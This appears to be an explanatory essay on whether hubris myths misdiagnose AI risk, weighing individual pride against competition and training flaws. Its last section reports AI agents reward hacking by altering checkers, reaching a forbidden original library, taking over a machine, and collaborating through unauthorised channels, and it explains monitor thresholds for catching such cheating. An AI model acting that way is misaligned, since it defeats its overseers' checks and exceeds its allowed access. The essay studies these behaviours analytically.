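# Do hubris myths misdiagnose AI risk? Individual pride and structural pressure

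## What the hubris myths say, and what it would mean for them to mislead

In a hubris story, someone exceeds a proper limit out of pride and is punished with ruin. Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed several such stories from antiquity, above all those of Icarus, who flew too near the sun, the people who built the Tower of Babel, and Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. The objection to using these stories is that they misidentify the source of the danger. On this view, advanced AI is dangerous mainly because companies and states compete and fail to coordinate, and because engineers cannot yet specify exactly what they want a system to do. A tale about one arrogant maker leaves all of that out. People seldom state the objection as a single thesis, and it mixes a claim about causes with claims about blame and policy.

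### The three stories

Ovid tells the story of Icarus in *The Metamorphoses* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2000). King Minos is keeping the craftsman Daedalus on Crete and controls both land and sea, so Daedalus builds wings from feathers, thread and wax to fly home. He fits a pair to his son and warns him that moisture will weigh the wings down if he flies too low and the sun will scorch them if he flies too high. Past Delos, Icarus begins to enjoy himself, leaves his father's course and climbs. The wax softens, and he falls into the sea and drowns. Daedalus sees the feathers on the water and curses his inventions.

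No god punishes anyone in Ovid's version, though he hints at a moral reading. He remarks that Daedalus altered the natural order, and he imagines a ploughman below who takes the two flyers for gods. The sun's heat melts the wax on Icarus's wings, while Daedalus, flying with the same kind of wings at the height he had recommended, survives. The plainest reproach to Daedalus comes in the next episode and concerns an earlier crime. As he buries his son, a partridge cackles with joy. The bird is his nephew Talus, a boy of twelve who had invented the saw and the compasses. Daedalus had thrown him from Minerva's citadel out of jealousy.

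The Babel story takes up nine verses of Genesis 11. All people speak one language. They settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and start work on a city with a tower that is meant to reach the heavens. They hope that this will win them a name and keep them from being scattered. God comes down to look, observes that nothing they imagine will now be beyond them, confuses their language and scatters them, and they stop building. Smith points out in *When Man Reaches for Heaven* that the project fails because the builders can no longer understand one another, not because of a structural flaw. The passage names no architect or king and does not use the word "pride".

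The Prometheus myth has two main Greek sources. In Hesiod, a poet of around 700 BC, Prometheus cheats Zeus over the division of a sacrificial ox, Zeus withholds fire from humankind, and Prometheus steals it back. Zeus chains him and sends an eagle to feed on his liver. Zeus also punishes the people who received the fire by sending them Pandora and her jar of evils. The tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, presents Prometheus as a benefactor who has taught mortals writing, numbers and medicine, and Zeus as a new and violent ruler. *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*, an essay on the World Economic Forum's site, is even more favourable to Prometheus. It notes that his name means "foresight", calls people who warn about AI "Prometheans", and compares the optimists to his careless brother Epimetheus, who accepted Pandora as a bride.

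Modern users take a plot with four parts from these stories: a limit on what humans may do, a proud creator, an act that crosses the limit, and a punishment. None of the texts fits this plot cleanly. Icarus crosses a limit, but he made nothing and nobody punishes him. The Babel story has a punishment, but a crowd takes the place of the single creator, and some readers, including Pope Leo XIV, take the story to be about collective failure. Prometheus breaks the rule to benefit others. A critic who calls the myths misleading might mean either the ancient texts or the four-part plot, and the charge is much easier to make against the plot.

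### Hybris and hubris

The English word "hubris" has similarly drifted from its Greek ancestor. It now means pride or overconfidence that leads to a fall, but in many Greek states *hybris* was a serious criminal offence, and the cases usually involved violence or sexual abuse. This legal use conflicts with a view that classicists once shared, that the Greeks meant by *hybris* an arrogance that offended the gods by exceeding mortal limits. Fisher (2025), in *Hybris in Ancient Greece*, traces the modern English sense to that view.

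Fisher had proposed a different definition in a 1992 book. He took the core of hybris to be "the committing of acts of intentional insult", acts that deliberately inflict shame on someone. *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big* (Cairns, 1996) quotes this definition and disputes it. Fisher's main authority was Aristotle, who says in the *Rhetoric* that a person commits hybris by doing or saying things that shame the victim, purely for the pleasure of feeling superior. Hitting a man is therefore hybris only when the purpose is to dishonour him.

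Other scholars thought that this made the victim too important. Douglas MacDowell held that hybris needs no victim and consists in the self-indulgent enjoyment of excess energy. Matthew Dickie described it as a presumptuous disposition that makes someone forget how precarious human life is. Cairns argued that each side was partly right. Honour in Greek society was comparative, so a man who overrates himself is giving the people around him less honour than they are due, whether or not he thinks about them. Cairns cites a speech by Demosthenes in which Apollodorus, if he wins a lawsuit over money, will go on spending extravagantly while his defeated opponent lives in need. The speaker calls this hybris even though Apollodorus does not intend his spending as an insult.

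The two scholars have since moved closer. Fisher now accepts that he underplayed the disposition, but he insists that behaviour towards others is equally essential. He also separates hybris from what the Greeks called "thinking big", which they did not always condemn. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, lists further differences between the ancient and modern concepts. Some modern researchers see a "bright side" to hubris, whereas the Greeks never thought well of hybris. Modern writers also look for hubris only in people at the top, while elite Greeks readily accused their social inferiors of hybris for not keeping their place.

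The objection that hubris myths misdiagnose AI risk is aimed at hubris in the modern sense. To accuse AI developers of hybris in the Greek sense, an ancient accuser would have to show that they were treating other people as if they did not count, for instance by exposing them to a danger without asking them, because flying high is not hybris in itself. Cairns notes that in ordinary Greek usage, people who said a man acted "not out of hybris" but for some further reason were denying that he had acted from sheer insolence. A company that cuts short its safety tests to beat a rival has a further reason, so it would escape the charge on Aristotle's definition. It might not escape on Cairns's wider account, since Apollodorus did not.

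### The pattern applied to AI

Cairns, Bouras and Sadler-Smith (2025), in their *Introduction* to a volume on ancient and modern hubris, observe that commentators still invoke hubris to explain political and business failures. Writers on AI do the same. In *Time to panic?*, published in May 2023, Smart found the Babel story "eerily prescient" because its people worship their technology, use it for their own glory, and end in confusion. He added that society would need more than a naïve trust in regulation and international cooperation.

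Later that year TED released *How to keep AI under control* (2023), a talk in which the MIT scientist Max Tegmark used Icarus to warn against hubris in the pursuit of AI. He said that AI gives people remarkable intellectual wings, and that they should not be obsessed with flying them at the sun. One reply, which Malware News reposted as *Plato's Allegory of the Cave and the Mere Shadow Story*, rewrites the ending so that Icarus reaches the sun and comes home wiser. Its author calls the flight bravery rather than hubris but, like Tegmark, accepts that the story is about character.

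The clearest recent case is *The Digital Tower of Babel* (2026), a 21 March commentary in The Washington Stand by Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army officer. Maginnis writes that human pride "has not fundamentally changed in four millennia" and that only the building materials have improved. He describes the United States and China as racing to build AI for weapons and intelligence work faster than any system of governance can follow, and he mentions institutions whose interests diverge from the public's. He still concludes that the race lacks humility, and that the problem is the "posture" rather than AI technology.

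If pride has been the same for four thousand years, it can explain why a pattern recurs, but it cannot by itself explain why the danger has arisen now or why it is greater in one industry than in another. Maginnis himself says that the materials have changed, and in the same article he gives a second candidate, the race. A narrower version of the complaint avoids this difficulty because it concerns particular people, and others might have had their jobs. Still Water's *Icarus aflame* is about the hubris of "the captains of AI", the engineers turned chief executives who set the agenda for their companies.

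### Two questions about one grade

In 1981, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel worked out how an explanation by character and an explanation by circumstances can both be true. Haslanger (2015) builds on his example in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* A teacher with fifty students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and most people would explain this by saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful final paper. Garfinkel thinks this explanation is inadequate because the curve required Mary to write the best paper, not just a thoughtful one. Without the curve, any number of students could have earned an A for thoughtful papers.

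This rests on the idea that an explanation answers a question, and that the question contains a contrast, often unspoken. We can answer "Why did Mary get the A, and not Bob?" by comparing their papers. To answer "Why did only one student get an A, and not five?", we have to look at the teacher's rule of giving only one A, because there would still have been one A if the whole class had worked twice as hard.

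The curve rules out nearly all the ways to grade the class. With three possible grades for each of fifty students, there are 3^50 ways, about 7 × 10^23. The curve permits only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!) of them, about 3 × 10^15, or roughly one in 227 million. The students' efforts determine which of the permitted outcomes occurs, but all of them include exactly one A.

Garfinkel calls such constraints structural conditions, and a structural explanation accounts for what happens to a part through the whole it belongs to. Haslanger gives an everyday example. She hides a treat in a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls into a gully. The treat ended up there because it was in the ball. This explanation is better than one that traces the treat's path through the air inch by inch, because it would still hold if the throw were higher or the wind stronger. It is also more useful to her if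 she wants the treat back, because she can see that she needs to catch the ball.

Haslanger also separates a position from the person who occupies it, as one separates an office from its holder. We can ask the same two kinds of question about AI as about Mary. The first is why this company, and not its competitor, released a system before finishing the safety tests. The answer may well be its chief executive's temperament. The second is why companies in that market release systems early at all. The answer may be a fact about the market, and it may be the same whoever is in charge.

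In the example, the teacher set the curve and could have graded differently, so a student with a complaint would know whom to approach. Haslanger allows for this when she says that once we have identified a structure, we can ask why it exists rather than another. AI may have no equivalent of the teacher, only many parties whose separate decisions add up to a rule that none of them chose. Or some of those who now cite competition in their defense may have helped to start it, in which case their character matters again, because it helps explain why the structure exists.

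### Wrong cause, wrong culprit, wrong cure

A story can misdiagnose a danger by getting the cause, the blame, or the remedy wrong, and it can get one wrong without the others. Suppose that overconfident executives do cause accidents, but that investors choose them because overconfidence raises money. A story about pride would then have the cause right but put all the blame on the executives and none on the investors. Or suppose that competition is the entire cause and that Tegmark's audience, moved by Icarus, demands a halt to building superintelligence. They would be wrong about the cause but might be right about the remedy. Someone who preaches humility could be right that the leaders of AI companies are proud and still have no way to change that, whereas a liability law would apply to leaders whether or not they were proud.

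A rough way to check what caused an outcome is to consider whether it would change if different people held the same positions. This replacement test follows from Haslanger's distinction between a position and its occupier, though she does not use the name. If the outcome would stay the same, the explanation lies in the position; otherwise, something about the person matters.

By this test, Ovid's Icarus falls because of his character. Daedalus is in effect the control case, since he flies with the same kind of wings under the same sun and survives by keeping to the middle course. A more obedient boy would have survived too. A critic of hubris stories claims that AI is different because even a careful person in the same position would fail.

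The result of this test depends on who the replacements are. People chosen at random from the adult population may behave quite differently from the present leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The people next in line may behave much the same as the present leaders, since the process that selected those leaders for boldness would have selected their successors too. This is a selection effect, in which a process fills a position with people who already have a certain trait. Where it operates, swapping the leaders changes nothing even though their pride is doing real harm. Organisations can also create the trait. Dennis Tourish, a contributor to the volume that the Bryn Mawr Classical Review discusses, argues that researchers have dwelt too much on the pathologies of business leaders and too little on how businesses encourage hubris. An unchanged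 outcome therefore shows that replacing people is a poor remedy, but pride may still play a part.

Timing also matters, because replacing a chief executive today, when rivals already exist, is a different experiment from replacing the founders before the field existed. The effect could also be partial, since a replacement might delay a release by a year without preventing it.

### The argument in numbered premises

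The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes close to stating the objection in *Nexus* (2024), where he discusses two other stories. In the Greek myth, Phaethon insists on driving the chariot of the sun and nearly burns the earth before Zeus strikes him down. In Goethe's poem, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. Harari thinks both "misconstrue the way humans gain power". In each, one person acquires enormous power, and hubris and greed then corrupt him, whereas Harari holds that real power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. He adds that the fables offer no remedy except to wait for a god or a sorcerer, which encourages people to give up responsibility.

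Phaethon fits the four-part plot better than Icarus does, apart from having created nothing. The apprentice fits it badly. In Harari's own retelling he wants to make his chores easier, which is hardly pride. Harari's reason for rejecting the fables is also a more general one than the critics of AI hubris stories need. That power depends on cooperation does not yet show that competition makes AI dangerous. The full argument has to be put together from several claims:

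1. People who apply hubris stories to AI trace the danger mainly to the pride of the individuals who build it.
2. The danger comes mainly from other sources: competition between developers and between states, failures of coordination, and misspecification, which is a gap between the objective on which engineers train a system and what they want from it.
3. These sources would operate on whoever held the developers' positions, so that replacing the present leaders with humbler people would leave the danger about as large.
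4. People do not deserve the main share of the blame for an outcome that they could not have changed by acting differently.
5. Audiences who accept a story with a culprit come to prefer remedies aimed at the culprit over remedies aimed at incentives or at engineering.
6. Remedies aimed at culprits do little to reduce the danger, or they get in the way of remedies that would.

If the first three premises hold, hubris stories misdiagnose the cause of AI risk. The fourth premise then implies that they also mislead about blame, and the last two imply that they mislead about remedies. Harari asserts something like the first premise about his two fables, and he denies that individual psychology is the source of the trouble. His worry about remedies differs from the fifth premise, because he fears passivity and says nothing there about scapegoats. Premises 3 to 6 are a reconstruction of what a critic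 would need to get from a mistake about causes to mistakes about blame and policy.

These claims need very different kinds of support. The first is about how people read, and Maginnis is an awkward case for it because the pride he has in mind belongs to humanity at large. The second combines causes that can occur separately. A developer with a modest founder and no competitors would have nobody to race, but could still train a system on the wrong objective. The third is a counterfactual that nobody can test directly. The fifth could be tested with experiments on audiences, and the sixth could be checked against the history of other dangerous technologies.

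## The case that competition, not character, drives the danger

According to the second and third premises above, competition is a main source of the danger and would affect anyone who held the developers' positions. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone deliberately does harm with a system, for instance by spreading a faked video. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They object that both labels draw attention to the last link in a chain of causes, and that remedies then tend to target that link too, by punishing the offender or finding a more careful engineer.

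A structural perspective examines the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. It assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one agent behaved differently. "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

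This is close to the replacement test, except that Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine changing one agent at a time. A risk that remains when one agent changes could still fall a long way if every agent changed at once. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to stories about a single proud inventor than to Maginnis, who wants humanity as a whole to be humbler.

AI can change the situation people are in, and that situation can affect how they build AI. If AI helped states find each other's missile submarines, leaders would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The effect of the situation on how people build AI can be seen in a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched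 the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

Later writers have refined the idea. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, treats structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a third category alongside accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident but also had structural causes. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk into "antecedent structural causes", "antecedent system causes" and harmful feedback loops, and argues that a larger social and technical system also influences accidents and misuse.

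### Moloch

People who hold the structural view have their own myth. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for modern civilisation. The post is about multipolar traps, in which competitors pursuing one goal can each get ahead by giving up something else they value. Once one does, the others have to follow or lose. They end up in the same relative positions, but without what they gave up. In overfishing, a standard example, each boat gains from a bigger catch, but the fish run out if every boat takes one.

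Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and gives Ginsberg's answer, Moloch. He does not believe in the demon. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he explains that picturing the system as a being with a will of its own shows how little it resembles one. Myths can evidently express structural explanations, so the objection to hubris stories cannot apply to myths in general.

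His remedy is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because it resembles the ambition in hubris stories. He describes the goal as to "kill God", and he hopes for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values from competition.

### Two games between two developers

A simple game shows how such a trap can catch people who are not proud. Two developers each choose whether to be cautious or to race, without seeing what the other chooses. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to the developer choosing, including everything that developer cares about.

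| Own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 in the first game, 2.5 in the second | 2 |

In the first game, if a developer's rival is cautious, the developer gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the AI industry as a similar collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and all stay in much the same positions in the race.

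Both developers could be modest people. A developer that stays cautious while its rival races may get a payoff of only 1 because the company that comes second goes bankrupt, or because its founder sincerely believes the rival will be careless with the technology. Neither reason involves vanity, and humbler founders facing the same payoffs would race too.

But the payoffs depend partly on what people care about. Whatever its rival does, a developer who races gains 1 and makes the rival lose 2, so it would stop racing if it cared about the rival more than half as much as about itself. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, suggests that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. In this game that would not be enough if the remaining 5 per cent of their concern went to the rival. However, the table leaves out the public, and even a slight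 concern for each of several billion people could outweigh a prize. The racing developers in this game lack regard for others, which a Greek accuser might have called hybris on Cairns's wider account.

Now suppose that a developer who races alone may well cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including itself, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. The risk of shared ruin would also lower the figures in the right-hand column, but only their order matters here. Caution is now the better response to a cautious rival, giving 3 rather than 2.5, but racing is still the better response to a racing rival. Mutual caution is therefore stable, as mutual racing already was, because neither developer gains by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

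Each developer's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other. If it thinks the rival will be cautious with probability p, caution is worth 3p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Caution is the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

The two games call for different policies. In the first, each side would gain by breaking a promise to be cautious, even if it trusted the other completely, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 for racing, such as a fine, legal liability or public disgrace, would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. In the second game, the developers mainly need reassurance, for example from inspections that let each see that the other has slowed down. Character also matters more in the second game, because a leader whom rivals trust may be able to move both sides from racing to caution.

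*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out when one game turns into the other. Suppose a pause by both sides is worth 0, winning the race is worth W, and a disaster is worth −D to everyone. If a lone builder's AI causes disaster with probability p, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than a mutual pause when p is greater than W/(W + D). The threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have publicly put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

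A developer who underestimates the risk may therefore think it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is really in a stag hunt. Personal motives also affect W. A commenter on the post points out that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age has an enormous private reason to hurry.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result with a symmetric race between two players, such as the United States and China. In that race, the harm from a shared disaster cancels out when each side compares building with waiting, however large the harm is. The two results are compatible, because fear of disaster restrains a developer only if holding back would make disaster less likely. If the rival is going to build anyway, at the same risk, the disaster counts equally against building and against waiting. The same thing happens in the philosophy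 teacher's model whenever the other side builds, so which game the two sides are actually in depends heavily on what each expects the other to do.

States find it harder than companies to settle those expectations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is difficult when no sovereign has authority over the competitors. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, since cooperation and perhaps deterrence could guard against a dominant adversary at lower risk. But mutual cooperation is also better for both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each has an incentive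 to defect, so the argument also depends on states being able to sustain cooperation.

### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can be cautious to different degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

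A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop adjusting when gain and loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(en) and a 1 − μ/(en) chance of disaster. If μ/(en) is above 1, they choose total safety.

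Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
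| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. The model doesn't include the unilateralist's curse, the separate danger that one of many independent teams will be too optimistic and go ahead when the others would not.

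Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak can try to compensate by dropping precautions. When every team's capabilities are public, the leading team drops precautions if its nearest rival is close behind.

This model is one of the standard supports for the structural view, yet its outcome depends on a motive. The enmity term, e, represents how much the competitors mind losing to one another. The table shows that when teams know nothing about capabilities, halving e lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. A founder who cannot bear to see someone else get the credit has a high e. So does a government that fears what a hostile state would do with the technology, and so perhaps does a company in a market that rewards only the winner. The same term covers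 all three. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would work better on some sources of enmity than on others.

### Newer race models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed and the greater the risk of "doom". Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. On this account, an executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it need not be proud or hypocritical.

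In the same model, an individual firm has more influence than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption suggests. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But it is hard to make such a commitment credible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. At intermediate levels, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down to let safety catch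 up) are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high levels, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh's equations also show when the two firms would be better off pacing together from the safety threshold. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is worthwhile if racing carries an effective hazard of more than 5% a year. Firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they took any of society's losses into account, pacing would be easier to sustain, so the motives of the people in charge matter here too.

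In this model, information about rivals helps firms sustain pacing, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it can increase the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react, which gives each a reason not to cheat. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheat can build up a lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn only to judge how much safety to sacrifice.

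*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: one due to discounting the future, one to the hazard that firms impose on one another, and one to the contest itself. The first would remain without the contest, because a developer with no rivals might still hurry if it preferred profits now to profits later.

### People and language models in a race game

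The results of these models depend on assumptions about how developers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to run rival companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

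A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum was 10%, but only about 7 if it was 90%.

From the second round on, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. Players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

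Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, the figure was only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect in the paper's title is shakier. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this was significant only when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them).

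This modestly supports the structural view. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm others. A taste for gambles is also different from pride. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, which may reflect a lasting difference between people.

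In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, effectively putting different players in the same position. The models differed in how they responded to risk, to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive could also change the effect of rank. This is only weak evidence against the structural view, because models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race, and changing how they gave their answers could change their later choices.

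### Whether structure explains too much

If any risk can be viewed as structural, calling a danger structural rules nothing out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* partly concedes this, saying that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, although one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. In a later comment, its author had become more doubtful and thought that the concept mostly added confusing abstraction. The author wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a mixture.

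Game theory has a similar weakness. A theorist can choose payoffs after the event to fit whatever happened, using the first table above if developers raced and the second if they held back. The structural claim becomes testable when it predicts which changes would alter behaviour. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that an industry with fewer firms would spend a smaller share of its resources on speed, and Fudenberg and Koh predict that restraint would last longer if firms could not hide their progress. Explaining the danger by pride gives no particular reason to expect either effect.

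By this standard, the Uber crash is weaker evidence than it first appears. Other companies were developing self-driving cars in the same market, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not compare Uber with them, as they would need to do to show that competition explains the disabled brake. In Garfinkel's terms, they have helped to explain why companies in such a market cut corners, but not why Uber did and another company did not.

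The crash also shows that a structural cause need not excuse anyone. One commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to calling it an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were probably making the car less safe, perhaps because they feared for their livelihoods. According to another comment, the law has several categories between intent and accident, including recklessness and negligence. An engineer could be reckless while under pressure that anyone in the same job would have felt.

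## The case that the danger lies in how AI systems are trained

Unlike the engineers who switched off the Uber car's emergency brake, people who train AI models often do not know what they have changed, because they never write out the model's behaviour. They choose a way to score it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its scores. If the score is misspecified, meaning that it poorly matches what they want, the model may learn behaviour that nobody chose, even without pride or a race among developers.

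### How a score can reward cheating

Much of this scoring happens in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example, in which a program learning a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

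Suppose a developer wants a model to write working software and scores each attempt with ten automatic checks. Honest work passes seven of them. The model can also alter the checker so that it reports ten passes, without writing any software. If the model does this in 1% of attempts, the average score is 7.03. Honest attempts then score slightly below average, and attempts that alter the checker score well above it, so training makes altering the checker more common.

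This can happen quickly. If each round of training makes the two approaches more or less common in proportion to their scores, the ratio of alterations to honest attempts grows by a factor of 10/7 per round. Alterations go from 1% of attempts to about half after 13 rounds, and to 99% after 26. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make higher-scoring approaches more common. The calculation doesn't depend on the developer's character, so a humbler person using the same ten checks would get the same result.

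The developer can try to catch the cheating with a monitor. If the monitor detects a fraction q of the alterations and scores them zero, an alteration scores 10(1 − q) points on average, so honest work, which averages 7, scores higher once q is above 30%. But some tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, and honest work on these scores zero. Altering the checker then scores higher on average unless the monitor catches every case. The developer could give points for reporting that a task is broken. If the monitor catches 60% of alterations, a report would have to score more than 4 points to beat altering the checker. If it scored more than 7, though, the model would do better to call ordinary tasks broken too, unless the scorer could tell which ones really were.

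In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes similar behaviour in practice. One agent (a model that can use software tools and act over many steps) had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to make a post on a test site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine to change the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

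METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, according to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Because the figure covers only successful runs, it measures how far cheating inflated the results but leaves out attempts to cheat that failed.

### The right score and the wrong lesson

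In the ten-check example the objective itself is wrong, because a model can get a perfect score without writing any software. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the developer secures the checker during training, so that only working software earns ten. The model might learn to write working software, or it might learn to make checks pass. Both goals earn the same score throughout training, so the developer could not tell from the scores which one the model had learned. The difference would show only when the model later met a checker it could alter.

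OpenAI reports what may be a real case. It trains its models to share work among several agents, which communicate through a tool that OpenAI provides. It believes the models generalised from this training and began to collaborate through improvised channels on tasks that each was meant to do alone. Training then reinforced some of this unauthorised collaboration, so the second kind of failure led to the first.

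Another theory does not require any fault in the score. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that a model trained on human writing picks up the full range of human dealings, including threats and coercion. They place blackmail at the far end of a continuum that also contains ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Later training in helpfulness makes such strategies less prominent but does not remove them. By "structural", they mean patterns that the model has learned from people, not competition between developers. The theory explains how a model could produce blackmail but does not predict how often this should happen, so it is hard to test against explanations based on the score.

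### The Hugging Face incident

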